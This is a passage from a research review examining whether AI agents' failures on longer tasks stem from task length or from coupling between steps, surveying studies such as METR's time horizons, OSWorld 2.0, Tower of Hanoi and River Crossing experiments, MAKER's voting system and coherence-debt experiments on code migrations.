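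The models' answers were good enough 60% of the time, and the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take people ten times as long. Doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.08, which would be well below METR's cut-off of 1.28. Mertens and colleagues ran the same analysis on METR's software data and got a factor of about 1.4. That is lower than the 1.8 from METR's own fits, probably because Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to weak and strong models together.

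They ruled out several explanations for the difference. METR's suite has many tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones barely changed the slope in METR's data. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference, and even METR's guesses at human times are typically wrong by a factor of only about two. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, because the curve for computing and mathematical jobs was almost as flat as the overall one.

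The format of the tasks is a more likely cause. Each example was about 150 words long and contained all the information needed, and the models did not have to edit files or work with other people. A migration with 48 places to change wouldn't fit into this format. A worker who says a report takes 20 hours may also be counting research and meetings that the example leaves out. The longer tasks may therefore have had little more coupling than the short ones, and a structural account would then predict a flat curve. But inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve, because short and long tasks look more alike than they are if raters sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones.

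Mertens and colleagues suggest a way to connect the slope to task structure. In their model, a task that takes a person time T has N₀ × T^γ steps that depend on one another, and a fatal mistake in any of them ruins the result. With a larger γ, the number of steps grows faster as tasks get longer, and the curve is steeper. Differences in slope between occupations would then reflect differences in coupling between steps.

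The estimates don't obviously support the idea that coupling between a task's parts determines how steeply success falls with task length. Success fell most steeply in personal care and service jobs and didn't fall at all in legal work, where documents probably have many clauses that must agree. However, the legal estimate comes from only 600 ratings, and its margin of error includes the average slope. Mertens and colleagues did not measure coupling, so their data can't confirm the idea either.

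### Why a flat curve makes a horizon unstable

Moving a success curve slightly up or down shifts the point where it crosses 50%, and therefore the horizon, very little if the curve is steep but a long way if it is nearly flat.

With all the models pooled, the fitted curve for answers that score 7 or more is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₁₀ t = 1.02/0.27 = 3.8, which gives a horizon of about 100 hours. Mertens and colleagues also fitted curves for stricter standards, which imply very different horizons:

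| Standard | Average success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | about 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | about 0.2 seconds |

Requiring the quality of an average worker lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points but makes the horizon almost 40 times shorter. The strictest standard gives a horizon of a fifth of a second, which is meaningless because no task in the study is that short. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% also shortens the horizon on the first curve from 100 hours to under three seconds.

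Doubling times also become misleading when the curve is this flat. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's original chart. But each doubling raises success by only about two percentage points. On METR's curve with β = 1, a doubling of the horizon raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 67%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the yearly rise in success rates, which was about 8 to 10 percentage points.

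### Long computer tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces 108 computer-use tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by matching receipts, emails and bank records, and revise the claim when a new email arrives. The designers wanted the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another, so they avoided repetition and strings of unrelated subtasks.

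The study compared how hard the tasks were for people and for agents. A task counted as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes, hard if it took over two hours, and medium if it took between those times. It counted as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

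Longer tasks were harder for agents, but many short tasks were hard too. The evidence about short tasks is limited because the human-easy group appears to have had only nine tasks, judging from the percentages. If four of those nine were hard for agents, the true share of such tasks that are hard for agents could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

Human time predicted how many steps the agents took better than it predicted their scores. The agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on about a fifth of the human-easy tasks and on none of the human-hard ones. They averaged between 301 and 450 steps on 18.9% of the human-easy tasks and 42.9% of the human-hard ones. In this benchmark, human time seems to be a reasonable measure of the amount of work in a task but a weaker predictor of whether an agent will do it well.

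However, the link is stronger when agents get credit only for finishing a task completely, as in METR's method. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Either effort or structural complexity could explain this decline. The designers check about 27 requirements per task, and an agent that meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 27 only 25% of the time. Adding requirements would lower that figure even if they were not coupled.

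These results also suggest that the gap between fields persists. METR estimated the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about twelve hours. Opus 4.7's horizon on these computer tasks must be under 45 minutes, so if it is at least as good as Opus 4.6 on software, its horizon is at least 16 times shorter on these tasks than on software.

The failures had several causes. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up kept moving, and the agent clicked where the close button had been in its last screenshot. This problem of perception and timing would hardly slow a person down. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed a rule partway through, and the agent kept following the old one. This failure fits the structural reading better, because a change in one part of the task required changes elsewhere. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents were weakest at finding and keeping track of information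 missing from their instructions. But it did not compare tasks with and without this demand that take people the same time, so the effect of the demand could overlap with the effect of task length.

### Is difficulty a single scale?

Some critics argue that no single measure of time could work across fields. Epoch AI illustrates this with an example from Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess in the early 1990s, they would have concluded that AI could handle tasks lasting hours or days. The same method would give today's chess programs horizons of decades. Epoch AI concedes that converting chess ratings to human time is speculative, but the example depends only on computers having become very good at chess long before they could do most other work.

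Chess also counts against a crude version of the structural reading, because it shows that tight coupling between a task's parts doesn't by itself make the task hard for a machine. Moving one piece can change the value of every other piece on the board, but chess programs deal with this by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. However, these programs work very differently from language models.

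Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects that time horizons don't describe the differences between human agents, who are the best examples of agents we have. Isaac Newton's and James Watt's unusual productivity is hard to explain by a longer horizon. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't mean Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

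In the comments, one reader replies that AI systems may have different limitations from people, so a measure that fails for people could still work for AI. For example, working memory explains much of the variation in human ability but might explain little among beings with vast memories. Scholl accepts that AI may need different measures, but still thinks it's useful to check a measure by applying it to people. Another reader points out that METR's trend is an empirical finding and can be useful for prediction without a theory of difficulty. This seems right for software, where human time does predict AI success. But the trend doesn't help in fields where human time is only weakly linked to AI success, and Scholl's examples are a good reason to expect that such fields exist.

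METR's David Rein describes the purpose of human time more narrowly in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). The host, Daniel Filan, points out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replies that METR wants to leave out expertise, because other benchmarks already measure it, and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. On this account, METR is trying to measure something like effort. But Rein calls the number of actions a "mushy" idea and says METR is looking for other properties that explain why agents succeed or fail.

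People who design benchmarks often treat size and difficulty as different things. Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), he argues that adding more of the same to a task makes it bigger but not better, because "real difficulty is conceptual". Improving a small program can be as hard as improving a large one if the target is demanding enough. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but GPT-5 once got stuck in a simple text editor that it had opened and couldn't operate.

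This is an experienced designer's judgement, unsupported by success rates, and it is mainly about which tasks are worth including. A task with a thousand similar items may be conceptually easy, but small error rates still add up, as in the list of 48 fixes. Terminal Bench's own guidelines also set a minimum for human time, excluding tasks that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days.

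Bercovich's view is useful mainly for understanding how designers choose long tasks. METR's rule against tasks that split easily and the OSWorld team's exclusion of unrelated subtasks both make it harder to separate the effect of coupling from the effect of length.

### METR's reply

Kwa and colleagues at METR write that a horizon is always relative to a field, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people whose times it is measured against. On its time-horizon page, METR says it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Kwa's note on limitations gives an extreme case, a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world.

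This is a good answer to the chess example and to the gap in computer use. An agent can have a twelve-hour horizon in software and a much shorter one elsewhere, and both figures can be correct. But it makes horizons less useful for forecasting, because we need to know which set of tasks a job resembles before we can apply a figure to it. It also doesn't justify using a horizon where the success curve is nearly flat, as it was for Mertens and colleagues' tasks. METR accepts this too, and recommends reporting percentage scores when human time is only weakly related to success.

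The evidence from other fields therefore counts against human time as a general measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that the missing factor is structure. Poor perception and missing skills can produce the same pattern, and some of these weaknesses have disappeared quickly. When Epoch AI wrote about the original OSWorld in 2025, the best system scored a little over 40%. By mid-2026, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version. Those tasks take people only about two minutes, so the earlier failures probably had more to do with operating the screen than with keeping many parts consistent. A test of structure would have to hold both human time and the required skills constant.

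## Experiments that vary the length and the structure of synthetic tasks

Researchers who build tasks from puzzles or chains of arithmetic can lengthen a task without changing the skills it requires. They can also check every step instead of only the final result, and sometimes they can change how the steps depend on one another. These experiments can show what makes a task harder for a model, but most measured length in steps and did not time people, so they can't show whether people's working time would have risen by as much.

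### Length with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail at long tasks simply because the tasks are long. It distinguishes planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and leaves the model only the execution. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each word in a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18. The steps form a chain, because each total depends on the one before. But they are very loosely coupled, since the model needs only the latest total and never has to revisit an earlier step.

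Under Ord's half-life model, with steps in place of human minutes, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete H steps with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 50% success, the horizon H is 69 steps if the model gets 99% of steps right, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model at 99% needs to reach only 99.5% to double its horizon. Sinha and colleagues point out that progress can therefore look slow on short tasks while horizons grow exponentially.

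The models did worse than this formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to get about 4.5% of steps wrong from the start to do that badly. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately and found that accuracy declined as the task went on.

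To find out why, they edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled record with more errors. The length of the record also mattered, because smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless record. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a flawless record, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

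An agent's hazard can therefore rise during a task with hardly any coupling, so the rising hazard suggested by METR's repeated runs needn't come from coupled parts. But self-conditioning may not explain METR's results either. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and recent agents on METR's tasks also reason before they act. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one for online shopping.

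Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. None of the models that answered directly managed more than six. These scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show that models can differ widely on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The single-turn version has even less structure than the turn-by-turn one, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

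*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is another attempt to isolate length. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a long time, and each job is very simple. Performance often deteriorated over long runs. A later version covers a simulated year.

Simple decisions can still be closely connected. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark for agents that run vending businesses, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. An agent that spends all its money in the first week on drinks nobody wants can't buy better ones in the second. A longer run of *Vending-Bench* thus has more decisions and more links between them. The final balance doesn't show which of these caused a poor result, so the running-sum task is a much cleaner test of length.

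### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested whether steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. The model gets a starting number and two lists, a and b. It calculates each new value by multiplying the previous value by the next entry in a and adding the next entry in b. For example, if the starting number is 2, list a begins with 3 and 1, and list b begins with 1 and −4, the first two values are 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and 1 × 7 − 4 = 3.

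A 48-step task begins with the same 24 steps as its 24-step partner, including the arithmetic and the dependencies between steps. If the prefix assumption holds, the model should do equally well on those steps in both tasks.

Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length, and registered the plans in advance. In the first, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. In the next two experiments, the drop was between 9 and 14 percentage points, depending on the problems and the sampling settings. The fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Because 24 steps were too easy for this model, Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps, and success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer tasks.

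Most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came near the end of the shared steps. In the second experiment, with the developers' recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A hazard that depends only on the step number can't explain this difference, because both rates cover the same steps.

Making the task longer changes two things at once. The lists in the prompt get longer, and the model has to give more values. To separate them, Zhao also gave the model long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so Zhao tested the effect of adding that sentence to the short task as well. The table shows how much each change lowered success on the shared steps, in percentage points:

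| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values requested (and no sentence) | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists had the largest effect on both models, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. They also made its output 1.42 times as long, so Zhao can't tell whether the model had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or keeping track of its own longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, asking for more values clearly mattered too. Some of that effect comes from 69 runs of the 96-step task in which the model gave no readable answer, but the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps.

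These results don't fit either reading of the time horizon neatly. The shared steps involve the same work and coupling in both versions, but material that the model doesn't need for them makes them harder. A person could avoid this difficulty by covering the second half of the lists. If longer tasks in METR's suite also come with more files and longer instructions, agents may do worse on them from the first step, and researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of coupling.

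The experiments also suggest that comparing whole tasks of different lengths can exaggerate k, the measure of how an agent's risk changes during a task. METR's data allow only this kind of comparison. In the second experiment, Zhao estimated k at 5.2 by comparing whole tasks and at 3.6 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. Risk did rise during the runs, but less than the first estimate indicated.

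Restarting from a verified intermediate result solved most of the problem. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task with its own short lists. The model's failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task.

### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, compared four puzzles whose rules constrain the solver in different ways, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their talent agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor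 may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models had to list every move without running any code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it often made its first mistake only around move 100. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made its first mistake after about four moves.

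The difference between models' results on Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing looks like strong evidence that structure matters more than length. A simple method determines each next move in Tower of Hanoi, whereas each boatload in River Crossing has to leave an acceptable group on both banks and keep a route to the solution open. Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that models have seen few River Crossing puzzles with more than a couple of pairs in training, because such puzzles are rare on the web. They advise against using their results to compare puzzles.

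Comparisons within Tower of Hanoi are safer, and one resembles Zhao's finding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the shortest ten-disk solution, because the solver has to move the ten smallest disks out of the way first. The model therefore failed earlier in the same sequence of moves when it was part of a longer task.

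One of the two main objections to the study came from Lawsen (2025), who argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures reflected limits on how much the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution about 82,000, while Apple's limit was 64,000. Models also sometimes stopped listing moves early, and their output gave brevity as the reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

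Asking for a program instead of a list of moves changes the task. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks requires 32,767 moves, but a program of a few lines can generate them, and the same program works for any number of disks. An agent in METR's suite can write such a program, so the number of steps in a task depends on the tools available. Repetitive steps may add very little work for an agent that can automate them.

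The other objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had included such puzzles and scored models as failing them.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had failed well before reaching any output limit. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Giving the models the solution method didn't help, and DeepSeek-R1 still failed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words. These results answer the objection about output limits well, but they don't show that River Crossing is hard because of its structure.

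In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still consistently failed at about eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles and varied the size of the boat as well as the number of pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

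This result makes sense only if structural complexity means something other than the number of constraints. There is one constraint for each combination of an actor and someone else's agent, so five pairs have 5 × 4 = 20 constraints and 100 pairs have 100 × 99 = 9,900. But a four-person boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and so on for 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so none of the 9,900 constraints ever causes a problem. With five pairs and a three-person boat, the solver has to split pairs up, and very few sequences of crossings work.

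How the constraints are arranged therefore matters more than how many there are, as in the migration with one written rule. In River Crossing, difficulty seems to depend on how few of the available moves lead to a solution. A coupling score that only counted dependencies would rank the puzzles in the wrong order.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini had little difficulty with two-person boats, the size Apple used for three pairs. The early failures that Apple reported may therefore have had more to do with the models it tested than with the puzzle. People would probably also find the five-pair puzzle harder than repeating a routine 98 times, in which case the time they take would reflect at least some of the difference. None of these studies timed people on the puzzles, so we can't tell how much.

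### A million steps, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive language model that doesn't reason before answering. MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which sees only a description of the method, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next agent.

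Several agents answer the same question independently, and MAKER accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It throws away answers that are in the wrong format or unusually long, because these are more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, an answer that needs a lead of v votes is right with probability

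1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in a thousand moves. Without voting, its chance of getting through a million moves is effectively zero. If a move must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance of an error on any move falls to about one in a million, and the system completes the puzzle about 35% of the time. If the required lead is three votes, the chance of an error falls to about one in a billion, and the system succeeds 99.9% of the time.

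These figures assume that the agents' mistakes are independent. In an early test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in two separate attempts. But some moves in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model made the same mistake on a move nearly every time, more votes would make the system more likely to choose the wrong move.

MAKER shows that a long chain of dependent steps isn't necessarily hard. Each move depends on all the earlier ones, but only through the current position of the disks, which fits in a short message. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the rate of mistakes per move stayed about the same. In Zhao's experiments, by contrast, the prompt grew with the task, and the model did worse on steps that it could do in a shorter task.

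Dividing the work into small pieces was not enough. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for a few moves at a time, but they didn't use voting, and they made only minor changes to Apple's original prompts, which give the rules without a method. Voting on whole solutions wouldn't have helped much either. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over complete answers only slightly increased the number of steps a model could execute. On a long task, most complete attempts contain a mistake, so the correct answer may not have a majority. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reaching a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles before a vote.

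The same small model can fail within a few thousand steps or complete a million, depending on how researchers organise the work, which counts against treating the risk of failure per unit of work as a fixed property of a model. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the method that keeps the steps consistent, and finding these may be much of the difficulty of a coupled task. MAKER's approach would suit the 48 unrelated fixes, and also the migration once someone had written down the rule for the new format. Without that rule, 48 agents could each make a sensible choice and still produce incompatible code. Experiments that split software work between agents test this risk more directly.

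### Longer tasks on websites, computers and robots

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks that are more realistic than these puzzles. The tasks came from four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Their benchmark, HORIZON, includes more than 3,100 runs and mainly compares GPT-5-mini with Claude 4 Sonnet. In every domain, success dropped sharply once tasks were extended past a certain point.

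HORIZON defines two properties of a task that roughly correspond to length and structure. The intrinsic horizon is the smallest number of actions needed to complete the task. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. Compositional depth is the number of nested sub-goals or decision points. A plain sequence has a depth of one, while "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then combine the results" has a depth of three.

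HORIZON increases the length and structural complexity of tasks together, although varying them separately would be very informative. One method, depth extension, inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. Each insertion raises both the depth and the number of actions. The other method, breadth extension, joins several independent tasks into one. For example, an agent on a shopping site might have to summarise reviews of a brush, then look up the cost of a cancelled order and the cost of a pending one. HORIZON counts this as level three because it contains three tasks, even though none is nested inside another. A level-three task can therefore contain either three layers of dependent decisions or three unrelated tasks.

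The two methods also apply to different domains. Wang and colleagues mainly use breadth extension for websites and robots, and depth extension for operating systems. Their descriptions of databases conflict, since the definitions assign them to depth extension but an overview describes them as short tasks joined together. Success collapsed at lower levels on websites and robots than on operating systems and databases. This comparison can't isolate the effect of structure, because the domains need different skills and their levels differ in size. An extra level on a website is a whole new task, while an extra level on an operating system may be one or two permission checks. The earlier collapse on websites and robots therefore doesn't count against a structural account, which predicts that adding nested steps does more damage than adding unrelated tasks.

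As the robot tasks got longer, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%, and the GPT-5 model's fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%. If the combined tasks were independent and each was as easy as a short one, it would take about 12 of them to reduce the GPT-5 model's success rate from 93% to 41%. The scene had only three cubes, so the first extension almost certainly added far fewer tasks than that.

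Combining the tasks must have made them harder in some other way. Tasks that are meant to be independent may interfere with each other in a shared space, for example when an arm knocks over something it stacked earlier. The model also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't look at the scene and correct mistakes along the way. But Zhao's results show that a longer task can make the same steps harder even without interference. Judging from the percentages, each figure probably comes from only 27 attempts, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

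The choice of starting tasks exaggerates some of the declines. For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. A model that solves a task 70% of the time will sometimes get a perfect baseline score by luck. Its measured success rate would tend to fall on a second run, even if the task were the same length.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40. They conclude that planning errors and forgotten instructions are major obstacles in long tasks. In one of their examples, an agent shopping for a new product sets the right filter at the start, but many pages later puts a refurbished item in the cart. A structural account predicts failures like this, because a late decision has to agree with an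 early requirement. But length could also explain the failure, because the requirement was far back in the agent's record by then. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting the same amount of irrelevant browsing before a decision that depends on the filter and before one that doesn't.

### What it would take to cross length with coupling

A direct test would use at least four versions of a task: short and loosely coupled, short and tightly coupled, long and loosely coupled, and long and tightly coupled. All four should use the same kind of step and include the same amount of text, since Zhao found that longer lists alone can make a task harder. Researchers would also have to record success at the same checkpoint in each version, so that models don't score worse on long tasks just because there are more steps to get wrong.

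Zhao's third experiment is closest to this design. Besides the chain of calculations, it included a version in which each step was a separate sum with every number written out, so no step needed the result of another. Both versions came in lengths of 24 and 48 steps. Doubling the length lowered success on the first 24 steps more when the steps depended on one another, by 9.5 percentage points for the chain and 3.6 points for the separate sums.

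The result reverses if the increase in failure rate is measured as a ratio. Qwen3-8B's failure rate on the separate sums rose from about 0.1% on the short list to about 4% on the long one, a much larger proportional increase than on the chain. Zhao had not specified in advance what to conclude if the two scales disagreed, and reports the comparison as inconclusive. The chain also requires the model to find the right entries in two lists, whereas each separate sum already contains all its numbers. The chain may therefore have been harder because of these lookups rather than the dependence between steps.

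A third list, c, could remove most of this confound. In the loosely coupled version, each entry in c would be a number to use in that step's calculation. In the tightly coupled version, it would identify the earlier step whose result to use. The model would look up one entry from each of the three lists in both versions, but it would need to go back to its own earlier results only in the tightly coupled version. By changing the entries in c, researchers could also vary the arrangement of the dependencies while keeping their number the same. Each step could depend on the one before, on a step much further back, or on a single early result that many later steps share. Researchers should choose numbers hard enough to keep success well away from 0% and 100% in every version, and decide in advance which scale to use.

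People would also have to do the tasks. Suppose they take 40 minutes for 48 tightly coupled steps, but only 30 minutes for 48 loosely coupled ones. Researchers could then extend the loosely coupled task to 64 steps, so that it also takes 40 minutes, and print the same lists for both. If models completed the 64-step task more often than the tightly coupled one, human time would reflect only part of the effect of coupling.

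## Experiments that vary what an agent must keep consistent in code

In the puzzles and chains of sums, the prompt contained everything the model needed, but in a large program, an agent first has to find out what a change affects. It might fail at the 48-part migration because 48 linked edits are too many to keep consistent, or because it never saw a fact they depend on. Showing the agent more of the code would help with the second problem but not the first. Experiments on code can help separate these explanations, although most change more than one thing at a time.

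### Coherence debt

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task as a graph of coupled facts. Each node is a fact that matters to the change, such as a function's name, the expected value in a test or a rule in a migration guide. An edge joins two facts if relying on or changing one requires the other to stay consistent with it. Two files can be coupled even if neither refers to the other, for example because the same written rule applies to both.

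An agent can get a fact from its context, which is the text in front of the model, or from what the model learned in training. Coherence debt is the number of facts an edit needs that are in neither place:

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts the edit needs, R is the set of facts in the context, and K is the set of facts in the model's memory. The formula counts the facts in C that are in neither R nor K.

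Suppose part of the customer-number migration involves three files. The file customers.py defines the new numbers as text, eight characters long with leading zeros. The file export.py writes the numbers to a list for the company's bank, and test_export.py checks that the list has quotation marks around each number. The agent is about to edit export.py, and the edit depends on four facts:

- a: customer numbers are now text
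- b: they have eight characters, with leading zeros
- c: the bank's list needs quotation marks
- d: Python's zfill function adds leading zeros

The agent has read customers.py, so a and b are in its context, and the model knows d from training. The agent hasn't opened the test file, which contains c, so the debt is D = |{a, b, c, d} \ ({a, b} ∪ {d})| = |{c}| = 1. Reading the test file reduces the debt to zero. If customers.py then drops out of the context during a long session, a and b are no longer available and the debt rises to two.

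The formula ignores the edges of the graph, so coupling adds to the debt only by adding facts that an edit needs. The fortieth edit needs only one rule if that rule settles the new format, but it needs the 39 earlier decisions if every place has to match every other directly. If those facts are in the context, the debt is zero in both cases. An account based only on availability would predict that the tangled migration is no harder once the agent can see everything. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim this, and say that having every fact doesn't guarantee a correct edit.

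### Supplying and withholding facts

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries to control what models knew, and wrote a migration for each. Each migration has three files to edit, a change log and 12 requirements that a program checks. In 154 trials, models got a description of the change but no files or tools, and met none of the requirements. When the prompt also contained the change log and the source files, models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials. In the remaining trial, the model described the changes instead of writing the files.

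The zeros are unsurprising because nobody could guess the rules of an invented library, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat the comparison as a calibration. The trials with the facts supplied are more informative about structure, because only 213 of the 300 met all 12 requirements even though the model was given the rules and the code. If the requirements were independent and equally hard, a success rate of about 97% on each would produce this result, so the failures don't necessarily show that the requirements interfered with one another.

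The next experiment used a real migration between two versions of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. Models probably know this library from training, and 32 of 36 trials without any files passed the same 53 of the 79 tests. Mohammadi and colleagues then renamed the library and its parts. After this change, 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, passed the same 24 tests. These covered ordinary programming, while the failed tests required the new names and rules. When models of different ability fail the same tests, the cause is more likely to be knowledge they all lack than differences in how well they manage complexity.

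To measure what a single missing fact costs, they built tasks from eight groups of three files. Each group depends on its own secret number, which appears in only one place, and has four tests. They withheld the number from some of the groups and ran six trials at each level:

| Groups without their number | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests passed, out of 32 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

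In a separate version, they either deleted the file that held the number or replaced its contents with a stub of the same length. The median trial lost exactly four tests for each missing number.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a missing fact affects only the work that depends on it. But they built the eight groups to be independent, so a mistake in one could not spread to another. Within a group, where the files are coupled, one missing number made all four tests fail. If all eight groups had depended on the same number, withholding it would presumably have made all 32 tests fail. The experiment never varied how much work depends on a fact, which is itself a matter of structure.

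Another version of the experiment could keep the eight numbers and the 32 tests but change what each group depends on. Each group could use only its own number, as now, calculate its values from the previous group's, or use all eight numbers. With every number in the prompt and equally hard calculations, success should be the same in all three cases if it depends only on whether the numbers are available.

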